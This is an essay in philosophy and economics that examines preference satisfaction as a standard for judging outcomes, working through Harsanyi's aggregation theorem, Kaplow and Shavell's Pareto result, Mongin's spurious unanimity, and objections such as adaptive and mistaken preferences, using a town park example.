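# Why satisfying preferences is not enough, and whose preferences should count

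## What does it mean to judge by preference satisfaction?

Preference satisfaction is a standard for judging outcomes, policies and actions. By this standard, one outcome is better than another when it gives people more of what they prefer, and nothing else matters. Many economists rely on it when they advise governments. Some utilitarians treat it as the whole of ethics, and much work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people want them to) also uses it. Critics object that some preferences are bad for the people who have them and that others deserve no weight. They add that how badly people want something, or how much they can pay for it, is a poor measure of their claim to it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson contrasts the way buyers value a good in a market with the way citizens value it when they give one another reasons.

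Suppose a town council is deciding whether to turn a small park into a car park, and it surveys the town's 1,000 adults. Of these, 600 want the car park, though not very much, 300 care a good deal about keeping the park, and 100 don't mind either way. Suppose too that the council can measure strength of preference on a single scale, where each supporter of the car park scores 1 and each defender of the park scores 3. The car park gets 600 points and the park gets 900, so the council keeps the park. If the defenders had cared half as much, the park would have got 450 points and the council would have built the car park.

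The council didn't need to know why residents wanted what they wanted, because it counted only what each person preferred and how strongly. Some of the 300 take their children to the park, and one of them scattered a parent's ashes under the lime trees. One man among the 600 wants the benches gone because teenagers sit on them. If a resident argues at the council meeting that a town should have one place where people can sit without buying anything, her argument affects the result only if it changes what somebody prefers, or how strongly.

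### Preference, satisfaction and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. A preference is an evaluation, so the belief that the car park would hold eighty cars is not a preference. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the impersonal statement that parks are better than car parks. It is also comparative, so being fond of the park is not a preference unless the person ranks something below it. On one common reading, economists always mean a person's total preference, which is her ranking all things considered. A resident may favour the car park when she thinks of her shopping and the park when she thinks of her children, and her total preference is the ranking she reaches after weighing the two.

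The council can ask people what they prefer, which yields stated preferences, or infer it from what they do, which yields revealed preferences. For the second, it might count the cars that circle the high street and the people on the grass. Some economists go further and say a preference is just a pattern of choices. Others think it is a state of mind that helps explain those choices.

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) gives the usual definition: a preference for some state of affairs is satisfied if that state of affairs occurs. The person doesn't have to feel anything, although the word "satisfaction" suggests a feeling. A woman who grew up in the town and moved abroad might still want the park to survive. If the council keeps it, her preference is satisfied even if she never hears the news. If the council paves it, her preference is not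 satisfied, even if a cousin tells her the park is safe and she feels satisfied.

Utility, in this setting, is a number that represents a place in a ranking. Call one of the defenders Ana. She prefers the park to the car park, and any pair of numbers that puts the park higher will represent this:

u(park) > u(car park)

Utility numbers show only the order in which a person ranks her options, so 2 and 1 represent a first and second choice as well as 200 and 1 do. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity, and that social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. From then on, economists treated preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of writing it down. Numbers can represent a person's preferences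 only if she can compare every pair of options and her ranking is transitive, which means that if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she also ranks X at least as high as Z. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the lime trees or the bakery that depends on passing drivers has no utility number for either, at least not yet.

Numbers that record only an order cannot support the council's sum, since Ana's 2 could as well have been 200. For that the council needs a cardinal scale, on which the size of the gaps means something. The standard way to build one, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, uses gambles. Give Ana's best outcome (the whole park) the number 1 and her worst (the whole car park) the number 0. Then offer her a compromise in which the council paves half the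 park, and ask what chance of keeping all of it, with total loss as the alternative, she would find exactly as attractive as the compromise. If her answer is 70 per cent, the compromise gets the expected utility of that gamble:

u(half) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Like a temperature scale, this scale lets us compare one gap with another, but its zero and unit are arbitrary and set separately for each person. We therefore can't yet compare Ana's 1 with her neighbour Ben's 1. In the survey, we treated the scores of 1 and 3 as if this problem had already been solved. Utilitarians assume a common unit, and economists who do cost-benefit analysis use money. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) describes the economists' method as measuring welfare by preference satisfaction and taking willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something, as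 the sign of what people prefer.

### When people's preferences conflict

The Pareto principle doesn't require measuring how strong people's preferences are. It holds that X is better than Y if at least one person prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X. If Ana would like another lime tree by the gate and Ben doesn't care either way, the park is better with the extra tree.

If Ben dislikes lime trees, the principle yields no ranking. Economists also use it to define efficiency. Hausman and McPherson (1998) describe a Pareto-optimal arrangement as one in which nobody can get more preference satisfaction without somebody else getting less. The town can only pave or not pave, and both options are Pareto optimal because switching from either one to the other would disappoint hundreds of people. So a council that cared only about efficiency in this sense would have no reason to choose one over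 the other.

When preferences conflict, they have to be combined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several ways to do so. Adding up strengths favors saving the park, 900 to 600. A majority rule ignores strength and favors paving it, 600 to 300. Treating every conflict as a draw leaves the two options level. These methods all use only preferences, yet they give different results for the same survey, so "judge by preference satisfaction" is an incomplete instruction until someone adds a rule for combining them. Utilitarians and cost-benefit analysts use addition, which decided the case above. The entry also mentions a different remedy, in which the people concerned negotiate or discuss until their preferences conflict less. This changes the preferences themselves rather than calculating from a fixed set.

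### Welfare and welfarism

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for her. Fumagalli sorts theories of it into the usual families. Mental state theorists hold that a person is well off to the extent that she has certain experiences, such as pleasure or happiness. Objective list theorists hold that she is well off to the extent that she has certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Preference satisfaction theorists hold that she is well off to the extent that her own preferences are satisfied.

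People can measure welfare by preferences without holding a preference satisfaction theory of welfare. A preference satisfaction theorist thinks that Ana's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. Someone else may think only that her preferences are good evidence of her welfare, assuming that she is trying to benefit herself and is a fair judge of how. The two could send out the same survey and interpret the results in the same way, but still disagree about what they had measured. If Ana is mistaken about her own good, the person who treats her preferences as evidence can say that the survey measured her welfare incorrectly.

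Preference satisfaction theorists also disagree about which preferences matter. Suppose a resident prefers a car park to a park because she believes that parking will be free, but the council plans to charge for it. Her actual preference is for the car park, though her informed preference, what she would prefer with full relevant information and sound reasoning, may be for the park. Fumagalli divides informed preferences further. He reserves "informed" for preferences that people are able to form on accurate information and considered judgement, which can still be incomplete and a little inconsistent, and uses "ideal" for those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. The difference is large in practice, because the council can easily show the resident the proposed charges but cannot give her complete information and unlimited powers of thought to find out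 what she would then prefer.

Welfarism holds that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off the individuals in it are, and it is compatible with any theory of what welfare is. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng describes it as utilitarianism without the adding up. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, but a welfarist may combine the same information in some other way. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) defends both views, but he distinguishes people's preferences from their welfare and bases his utilitarianism on welfare. So a strict welfarist can still deny that the council should add up preferences.

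### Three meanings of "preference"

Economists use the word "preference" in several senses, which explains part of the standard's appeal and a fair amount of the confusion about it. A person's preference can mean her choice, which is the option she in fact picks; her motive, which is the liking or concern that moves her to pick it; or her welfare, so that to say she prefers X is to say that X is better for her. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen did most to distinguish these senses. Anderson (2001), commenting on Sen's work in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, instead lists the theories that economists base on the concept, those of behaviour, welfare and rationality: they assume that people act so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, define welfare as the satisfaction of those preferences, and call an act rational when it satisfies them best.

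In ordinary shopping the three meanings usually coincide, so nobody has to say which one is in use. They differ in an example from the literature on choice. Erna is a guest at dinner, and the only fruit left in the basket is one apple. She is polite, so she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple.

If preference means choice, Erna prefers nothing to an apple when the apple is the only fruit left, but prefers an apple to nothing when there is also an orange. This breaks a common consistency condition, which says that removing an option she wasn't going to pick shouldn't change her choice. If preference means motive, her preferences are the same in both cases. She would like an apple, and she doesn't want to be the guest who takes the last piece of fruit. If preference means welfare, and we suppose that she is still hungry and the apple would do her good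 in either case, she prefers the apple in both. An economist asked whether Erna prefers the lone apple to nothing could therefore correctly answer "no" based on her choice, "she wants it, but she wants more not to be rude" based on her motives, or "yes" based on her welfare.

The council in the park case also shifts between these meanings. Its count of cars on the high street records choices. Its survey forms come closer to recording motives, which can be of any kind. A driver who would gain from the car park might vote for the park for the sake of other people's children. Sen calls this commitment, meaning action on principle at one's own expense. When the council then announces that the town is better off with the park, it is making a claim about welfare, which neither the count nor the forms establish on their own.

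### The three claims inside the standard

The preference standard, in full, is the view that outcomes, policies or actions are to be judged only by how well they satisfy people's preferences. It combines three claims:

- The welfare claim: a person is better off exactly to the extent that his or her preferences are satisfied.
- The completeness claim: nothing matters to the evaluation except welfare in that sense.
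- The equal-weight claim: preferences of equal strength count equally, whatever they are for and whoever holds them.

The best case for counting every preference supports all three together, and it rests partly on mathematical theorems. But a critic can reject any one of the three without much affecting the other two.

Someone who rejects the welfare claim might think that Ana could get everything she prefers and be no better off. He can still hold that a council has an equal duty to give each resident what they ask for, whether or not it does them good. He would then still judge by preferences alone, but no longer call the result welfare. Ng instead keeps the idea that only welfare matters and denies that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. The question "Does getting what we prefer make us better off?" tests the welfare claim.

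The man who wants the benches gone poses a problem for the equal-weight claim. A critic may accept that he would be better off if the teenagers had nowhere to sit, and that only welfare counts, yet still refuse to give his preference any weight. Philosophers use the term "laundering" for removing or correcting preferences before counting them. "Should cruel, prejudiced or meddling preferences count?" covers objections based on what a preference is for. "Does a stronger preference, or a bigger budget, give a stronger claim?" covers the other half of the equal-weight claim, the assumption that strength is the right thing to measure.

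Someone could also accept that preferences determine welfare, and that everyone's preferences count equally, but still think the council has left something out. Perhaps it matters whether the residents had a chance to argue about the park before the council decided, even if the argument would have changed no one's mind and the total would still have been 900 to 600. This is an objection to the completeness claim, which is the claim most directly at stake in Anderson's contrast between market and democratic valuation, in the evidence on whether people value things differently as buyers and as citizens, and in the question of whether democratic valuation escapes the problems of counting preferences.

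## What is the best case for counting every preference?

Defenders of the preference standard argue partly from respect for persons and partly from mathematics. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian and Nobel prize-winning economist, used both kinds of argument. His essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), relies on a principle he calls preference autonomy. He writes that when we decide what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

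### Preference autonomy

Harsanyi settled on a person's own preferences as the standard of welfare partly by ruling out the alternatives. The older utilitarians measured welfare by pleasure, but he thought people plainly want other things. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and his own pleasure is secondary. The philosopher G. E. Moore measured welfare by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those we have in friendship or in front of a painting. Harsanyi replied that people don't aim only at such states, and that he couldn't see how anyone would prove they ought to.

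In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi lets informed preferences replace mistaken ones, but the final standard is still the person's own. If this is right, a paternalist, who overrides people's choices for their own good, usually has nothing to appeal to. Harsanyi considers a drug user who decides after careful thought that he wants to quit. He would be better off quitting, even if he keeps giving in. But if he decides after equally careful thought that he is better off carrying on, we have to accept that too. Harsanyi also mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A doctor who judged Freud's good by his comfort would have overruled him.

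The argument from knowledge is more modest, because it supports only a presumption in favour of people's choices, whereas preference autonomy supports the welfare claim itself. People usually know more about their own lives than an official does, and the council could learn about the ashes under the lime trees only from what one resident wanted. This is a good reason to treat preferences as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh them. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a man called Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, although only medicine A would help. His doctor knows more about this, so the argument from knowledge favours the doctor. Preference autonomy also favours A, but because Ron himself would choose it if he knew the facts.

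Defenders also value neutrality between ways of life. A council that counts preferences doesn't have to decide whether an afternoon under the trees is a better way to live than a quick trip to the shops. Harsanyi distrusted such judgments because they depend so much on upbringing. He pointed out that most people who grew up in slave-holding or caste societies claimed a clear intuition that their society's practices were morally justified. He admired the early utilitarians for requiring such practices to pass a test that gave no special standing to tradition or vested interests. Counting everyone's preferences equally is such a test, which is the main moral reason for accepting the equal-weight claim.

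Governments rarely count every preference. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who traced the idea that preferences should "count" to the individualist philosophy of the modern West. He added that law and custom stop even sane adults from eating and drinking whatever they think best, or from selling themselves to pay for present consumption. A defender of counting every preference can reply that some of these rules are mistaken and others protect third parties.

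I think the argument has a harder internal problem, because its reasons for counting preferences, respect and neutrality, aren't themselves preferences. Someone who counts residents' preferences out of respect for them may think that respect also requires hearing their arguments, which would contradict the completeness claim. Perhaps the defender's best answer is that respect is already our reason for choosing the procedure, so adding it as a separate item would count it twice.

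### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Preference autonomy doesn't settle how to combine preferences that conflict. Harsanyi thought mathematics could do much of that work. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that anyone who accepts a few modest-looking assumptions has to add up utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a modern statement of the theorem, which concerns a fixed group of people and an observer who judges on behalf of them all. It has three assumptions:

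- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the measure that gave Ana's half-paved park its 0.7.
- The observer also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The observer follows the Pareto principle when ranking gambles, and is indifferent between two gambles if everyone else is.

Harsanyi even called the last assumption the "individualism postulate", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. From these assumptions it follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities can represent the observer's ranking:

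U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ... + wₙUₙ

Here U is the observer's utility, U₁ is the first person's utility, and each w is a weight greater than zero.

To see why the observer has to add utilities, suppose the council has one vegetable plot to give away and both Ana and Ben want it. Each gets utility 1 from the whole plot and 0 from nothing. Each finds half the plot as good as a 50 per cent chance of the whole, so half the plot has utility 0.5. The council could split the plot or toss a coin for it. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between these, so the observer must be indifferent as well. She also uses expected utility, so she values the coin toss, and therefore the split, halfway between Ana getting the whole plot and Ben getting it. If she thinks those two outcomes are equally good, she can't think the split is any better. A rule that favoured equal shares of utility would rank the split above both,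 and would therefore break one of the assumptions. The same reasoning works for other chances and other shares, and only a weighted sum fits every case.

The example also illustrates the most common moral complaint. On Harsanyi's assumptions, tossing the coin is no better than handing Ana the plot, although the toss gives Ben a fair chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967, and Greaves lists him among those who doubt that expected utility theory should govern the observer's ranking. She also notes that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. Harsanyi answered that we should be at least as rational about the common interest as about our own affairs. If a coin toss between two equally good results adds nothing when I choose for myself, he saw no reason for it to add something when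 I choose for others. A critic can reply that the two cases differ because nobody else loses when I choose for myself.

### Why equal weights need a further argument

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Suppose the park example now has three residents and three options. Ana keeps her earlier numbers, Ben wants the car park, and Cleo, who owns the bakery, wants her customers to have somewhere to park and somewhere to sit.

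| | Keep the park | Pave half | Pave it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total, equal weights | 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Total, Ben's weight tripled | 1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The council should pave half the park if the weights are equal, and all of it if Ben's weight is tripled. Both sets of weights satisfy the theorem.

It is also hard to tell a weight from a unit. The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so we could run Ben's from 0 to 3, which would affect the totals just as tripling his weight would. So "equal weights" means nothing until we can say that Ana's unit is the same size as Ben's. People who train AI systems on many users' preferences face a similar problem, because they typically combine those preferences too, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

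Harsanyi got equal weights in two ways. One was to add an assumption of symmetry, that the formula should treat individuals equally. The other was a thought experiment he first published in 1953, a version of what people now call the veil of ignorance. Suppose someone has to choose between capitalism and socialism without knowing who he will be, and with the same chance of ending up in every social position. Harsanyi regards this choice as a moral judgement, whereas a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is only expressing a personal preference.

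Apply this to the park. The chooser has a one-in-three chance of being Ana, Ben or Cleo, with that person's tastes as well as his or her circumstances. Paving half is worth (0.7 + 0.4 + 1) / 3 = 0.7 to the chooser, against about 0.43 for paving it all and 0.33 for keeping the park. In general, the expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + ... + Uₙ) / n

The equal weights follow from the equal chances. Harsanyi chose equal chances because he thought moral judgement had to be impartial, so the argument won't persuade anyone who rejects impartiality, though few people would want to defend that view. The choice of decision rule is more open to dispute. The philosopher John Rawls independently developed a very similar device, but his chooser ignores probabilities and picks the society whose worst position is best. Harsanyi called that rule highly irrational. If he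 is wrong, an impartial chooser needn't maximise the average.

The chooser must also be able to compare Ana's gains with Ben's. Harsanyi says we do this by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and that families do it whenever they decide who most needs the last of the food. This relies on what he calls the similarity postulate: once we have allowed for such differences, we may assume that people react to things in much the same way. He admits that nobody can test this directly, but he argues that we already depend on it when we assume that other people have feelings at all, so it would be odd to reject it when we compare how much they enjoy a meal. I find this persuasive against the claim that comparisons are meaningless, but it gives the council little help in deciding whether Ben's unit is as big as Ana's.

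In an online comment on the theorem, Nebel mentions an alternative approach by the philosopher John Broome. On Broome's view, we compare benefits to different people by judging which counts for more, so we don't need to find a common unit first. But then we can't use the theorem to work out which benefit counts for more.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark doubt that the numbers in the sum measure welfare. Ana's 0.7 came from her attitude to a gamble. Perhaps half the park gives her only half as much welfare as the whole park, and her number is higher because she hates risk. In that case a sum of such numbers isn't a sum of welfare, and the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism in its original sense.

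Harsanyi answers that attitudes to risk usually reflect how much people care about the prizes. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the odds are terrible, and the natural explanation is that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to him as $5 does, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit on a car. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no settled numerical scale before decision theory. His utilities therefore couldn't misrepresent such a scale, he was entitled to supply one, and the dispute is mostly about words. This reply suits a preference satisfaction theorist especially well, because she thinks a welfare scale has nothing to measure except Ana's preferences. A hedonist could still say that Ana has some amount of pleasure, whatever gambles she'd accept.

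### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about how to add utilities, while Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard University studied rules that also count other things. Many people think that rewards should depend on merit, or that punishments should fit the crime, apart from any effect on how well off people are. A rule that gives weight to such things is non-welfarist. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), Kaplow and Shavell proved that every continuous non-welfarist rule will in some situation rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers. A rule is continuous if a tiny change in the amount of some good makes only a tiny change in the rule's score.

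The proof is short:

1. Since the rule is non-welfarist, there are two outcomes, X and Y, that give each person the same utility, but the rule scores X higher.
2. Give everyone in Y a little more of a good that they all want, such as bread. Call the result Y+. Everyone now strictly prefers Y+ to X.
3. Because the rule is continuous, a small enough amount of bread raises Y's score by less than the gap between X and Y.
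4. The rule therefore still ranks X above Y+, against everyone's preference.

For example, suppose a rule adds up people's utilities and then adds 5 points if punishments fit the crime. Three people each have a utility of 10 under two legal regimes, X and Y, but punishments fit the crime only under X. X therefore scores 35 and Y scores 30. Y+ is the same as Y, except that each person gets enough bread to raise his or her utility to 11. Y+ scores 33, so the rule still ranks X higher, although all three people would rather live under Y+. If people want punishments to fit the crime, that wish is already part of their utilities, so the extra 5 points benefit none of them.

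A rule could avoid this by giving up continuity. For example, it could rank outcomes by total utility and use fairness only to break exact ties. Such a rule ranks X above Y but reverses the ranking as soon as everyone in Y gets a crumb of bread, so it never conflicts with a unanimous preference. Few people who care about justice would accept this rule, because a crumb each would outweigh any amount of injustice.

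Another possibility is to let fairness decide whenever people's preferences conflict, and to set it aside only when they agree. That rule can rank regimes in a cycle, as it does if we add a regime Z in which punishments don't fit and the three utilities are 30, 9 and 30. The rule ranks Z above Y+ because neither is fair and Z has the larger total. It ranks Y+ above X because everyone prefers Y+. But it ranks X above Z because one person does worse under Z, so preferences conflict, and X is the fair regime.

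Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected in 2003 that the theorem covers less than the article's title suggests. It concerns one society with one set of utility functions. Specialists in social choice also expect a welfarist to use the same formula in every society, whatever its members prefer, and the proof doesn't establish that without further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree, but reply, I think correctly, that this doesn't matter for their purpose, because everyday principles of fairness use information other than utilities even within a single society, so the theorem applies to them.

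The more serious response is to accept the conflict and reject the Pareto principle. Sen and Williams write that if rights are valuable in themselves, we may have to give up Pareto optimality, because it depends only on utilities. Someone who takes this view can admit that everyone has less bread under the fair regime and say that the regime is still worth having. Defenders of the principle will ask who it is worth it for, since by hypothesis everyone would rather have the bread. That is a powerful question, but it assumes that things matter only because people prefer them or are made better off by them. That assumption is the completeness claim itself, so the question can't be used to prove it.

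### Which preferences go into the formula?

Both theorems show what to do with utilities, but neither settles what the utilities should represent. Harsanyi took them to represent preferences, as most of his commentators do. Greaves prefers to read each person's ranking as a ranking of what is better for that person, and the mathematics is the same. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding utilities, but gives no special support to adding preferences. A hedonist can use it to add up pleasure, as long as her ranking of gambles meets its conditions.

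The Pareto principle also changes depending on whether it is about preferences or welfare. Mongin separates it from what he calls compatible welfare, which says that we should choose what makes everyone better off. He takes that principle seriously, but he thinks economists have used its appeal to support a claim about preferences, and people can prefer what isn't best for them. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better for him on the whole. Mongin adds that tastes don't carry much weight by themselves. I can't justify more money for libraries just by saying that I like books, and it isn't clear why that should change if everybody likes them. Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He would link preferences to what should come about, as democracy does, or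 link each person's good to the general good.

The defender's answer is preference autonomy, the principle that what is good for a person is what she prefers, with her mistakes corrected. If that is right, making everyone better off and satisfying everyone's preferences are the same, and Broome's hybrid is harmless. So anyone who uses the theorems to defend the preference standard in particular still needs the argument from respect.

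Harsanyi's assumptions also don't exclude a preference for somebody else's suffering. Such a preference can be consistent, and the formula would give it a positive weight. Harsanyi himself removes malicious preferences before adding preferences up, so even he doesn't count every preference.

### When everyone agrees for different reasons

The Pareto principle is most attractive when everyone agrees, but people can agree because some of them are wrong. Mongin imagines a poor country, L, with old traditions of craft and farming, and a fast-growing neighbour, T. An international organisation offers to build a bridge between them at no cost to L. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do. One group wants to end a way of life it considers backward, and expects the bridge to do so by bringing in T's goods and techniques. The other group cherishes that way of life and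 thinks the bridge will bring a little convenience without changing it, because L is too small to interest T's businesses.

Suppose both groups give the present situation a utility of 0. The modernisers give sweeping change a utility of 1 and a preserved tradition −1, while the traditionalists do the reverse. The modernisers think sweeping change is 80 per cent likely, and the traditionalists think it is 20 per cent likely.

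Modernisers: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Traditionalists: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6

Both groups expect to gain, and each reasons correctly from its own beliefs. But their interests are exactly opposed, so if they agreed on the probability, one group would oppose the bridge (unless they agreed on exactly 50 per cent, when neither would care). Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that people's preferences can guide an observer only through the reasons behind them, and here the reasons conflict. He concludes that the organisation shouldn't treat L's agreement as a case for building.

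Harsanyi's theorem also runs into trouble when people disagree about probabilities, because it works with gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. When people differ in both their beliefs and their desires, and the observer has to be as consistent as they are, a strong form of the Pareto principle leads to a contradiction under fairly mild technical conditions. Under a weaker form, the observer has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, which is a kind of dictatorship. Mongin reports that most theorists respond by giving up the Pareto principle and keeping the observer consistent.

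He considers a less drastic repair, deferring to unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the value of the results. This blocks the contradiction and removes the bridge case, but he doesn't think it's enough, because agreement about probabilities can mislead too. Suppose an urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Someone then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd (zero counts as even). A person who drew white thinks the other probably drew black, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their shared answer is wrong. They would have realized this themselves if they had told each other what they drew.

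Defenders of the preference standard can answer that they never meant to respect mistaken beliefs. Greaves cites Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the view that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Harsanyi's treatment of Ron supports the same view. If the people of L knew what the bridge would do, one group would oppose it, and the spurious agreement would disappear. Defenders can also point out that Kaplow and Shavell's rules rank complete descriptions of the world, so no one could be mistaken about the facts of the bridge. Mongin argues, however, that people can agree for conflicting reasons even when nothing is uncertain.

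This is a good answer to the bridge case, but it makes the anti-paternalist argument harder to use. If a council counts only what residents would want with accurate beliefs, somebody has to decide which of their beliefs are accurate. In L, that person would have to tell a country that its unanimous wish for a bridge is no reason to build one.

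## Does getting what we prefer make us better off?

According to the welfare claim, people are better off exactly to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, so one case in which someone gets what she prefers and gains nothing is enough to refute it. Critics point out that people prefer things by mistake, care about matters that never affect their own lives, act from duty against their own interests, and learn to want little when they can get little. Defenders usually reply that only some preferences count towards welfare. Most of these replies have some merit, but they also make it harder to tell from what people say or do how well off they are.

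### Mistaken preferences

Vasanti, an Indian woman whose life the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has described, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She assumed that if she left him she would have to beg and sleep in the street. When she did leave, her own family took her back, which was contrary to custom. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, sets out Vasanti's ranking, from best to worst:

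1. a home and basic necessities, with no beatings
2. a home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings
3. no home or basic necessities, and no beatings

Vasanti settled for the second because she thought the first was impossible. If her preference was for staying over leaving, she got what she preferred and was worse off than she could have been. If her preferences were about results, her mistake was about what would happen if she left, not about what she preferred. Defenders of the welfare claim can take this latter reading, as Baber does. She points out that someone buying breakfast cereal can see everything on the shelf and will go home with the box she picks, so her choice is a good guide to what she prefers. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage has to guess at the consequences, so her choice depends on her guesses as well as her preferences.

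This deals with mistakes about how to get something, but people can also be wrong about what a thing will be like once they have it. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon, knows the hours and the pay, becomes one, and dislikes it for thirty years. She got the result she ranked highest. A defender could say that she lacked information about what being a surgeon feels like day to day. That may be true, but then her welfare depends on a preference she would have had if she had known more, and nobody could have discovered that preference by asking her at the time.

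### Preferences about distant matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines talking to a stranger on a train. She tells him what she hopes to do with her life, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. They never meet again. If she succeeds years later and he never hears about it, he still gets something he wanted, so by the welfare claim his life goes better from then on, even though nothing in it has changed.

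The woman who moved abroad and still wants the park to survive is in a similar position. If the council keeps the park, it isn't obvious that she is better off.

One possible repair is to count a satisfied preference only when the person knows about it. This excludes the case of the stranger on the train, but it also implies that what we don't know can't make us worse off. Suppose a man's wife and friends secretly despise him and hide it perfectly until he dies. He wanted them to love him and believed they did. A hedonist has to say his life went as well as it would have if they had loved him, because his experiences were the same. Many people are drawn to preference theories because they want to deny this, and the repair would prevent them from denying it.

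Parfit discusses a different restriction, which counts only a person's preferences about his or her own life. He imagines an exile who tried to bring up his children well. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made as a parent, but he never learns what became of them. Being a good parent was one of the things he wanted to do with his own life, so on this version he is still worse off. Parfit's preference about the stranger on the train doesn't count, because her career isn't part of his life.

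This seems closer to what most of us believe, but the boundary is vague. If the woman abroad spent twenty years campaigning for the park, its survival is arguably part of how her life went, but it probably isn't if she only signed a petition once. Many cases fall between these two, and the council can't tell them apart from its survey, which records only which option people prefer and how strongly.

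### Acting from duty

Amartya Sen tells a story in his essay "Rational Fools" (1977) about two boys with two apples, one large and one small. The first boy politely invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks him which apple he would have taken if he had chosen first. The first boy says the small one, of course. The second then asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one.

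The second boy's reply fails because people don't always choose what is best for them. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, even though he would have liked the large one better. Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill, you feel sympathy, and you benefit from stopping the torture. If it doesn't affect how you feel but you are ready to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Only commitment threatens the welfare claim, because a committed person may choose something she knows is worse for her than another available option.

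The philosopher Mark Overvold raised a related objection, that defining welfare as getting what we prefer all things considered makes self-sacrifice impossible. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade because, all things considered, he would rather save his friends than live. By this definition, he has done as well for himself as he could and has sacrificed nothing. But people do sometimes give up their own good for others, and a theory of welfare ought to allow for that.

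Counting only self-interested preferences would answer this objection only if we could say which preferences are self-interested. If they are the ones that aim at the person's own welfare, the definition is circular, because welfare is itself being defined by those preferences. If they are the ones about the person's own life, the soldier is still a problem, since whether he behaves bravely is surely a fact about his own life.

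Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, distinguishes a person's well-being from her success as an agent in pursuing all her goals, whatever they are. This reply conflates the two. A woman who damages her health by nursing her parents may have poor well-being while succeeding in her goals. Both may deserve attention, but a survey of total preferences doesn't separate them.

### Learning to want little

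In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce the idea of adaptive preferences, which people lower or reshape to fit the few options they have. If we judge how well off the fox is by his wants, and he really has stopped wanting grapes, he loses nothing by going without them. Elster thought this was the wrong result, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them. He contrasted the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself not to want what she can't have. He called this character planning and thought it was better than what the fox does, because she controls the change.

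Sen applies the idea to people who are poor or oppressed. They may be used to inequality, see no prospect of change, or accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies, and to want only what seems feasible to avoid constant disappointment. Sen argues that such people can look fairly well off when we measure happiness or satisfied desires, even though they are underfed and overworked.

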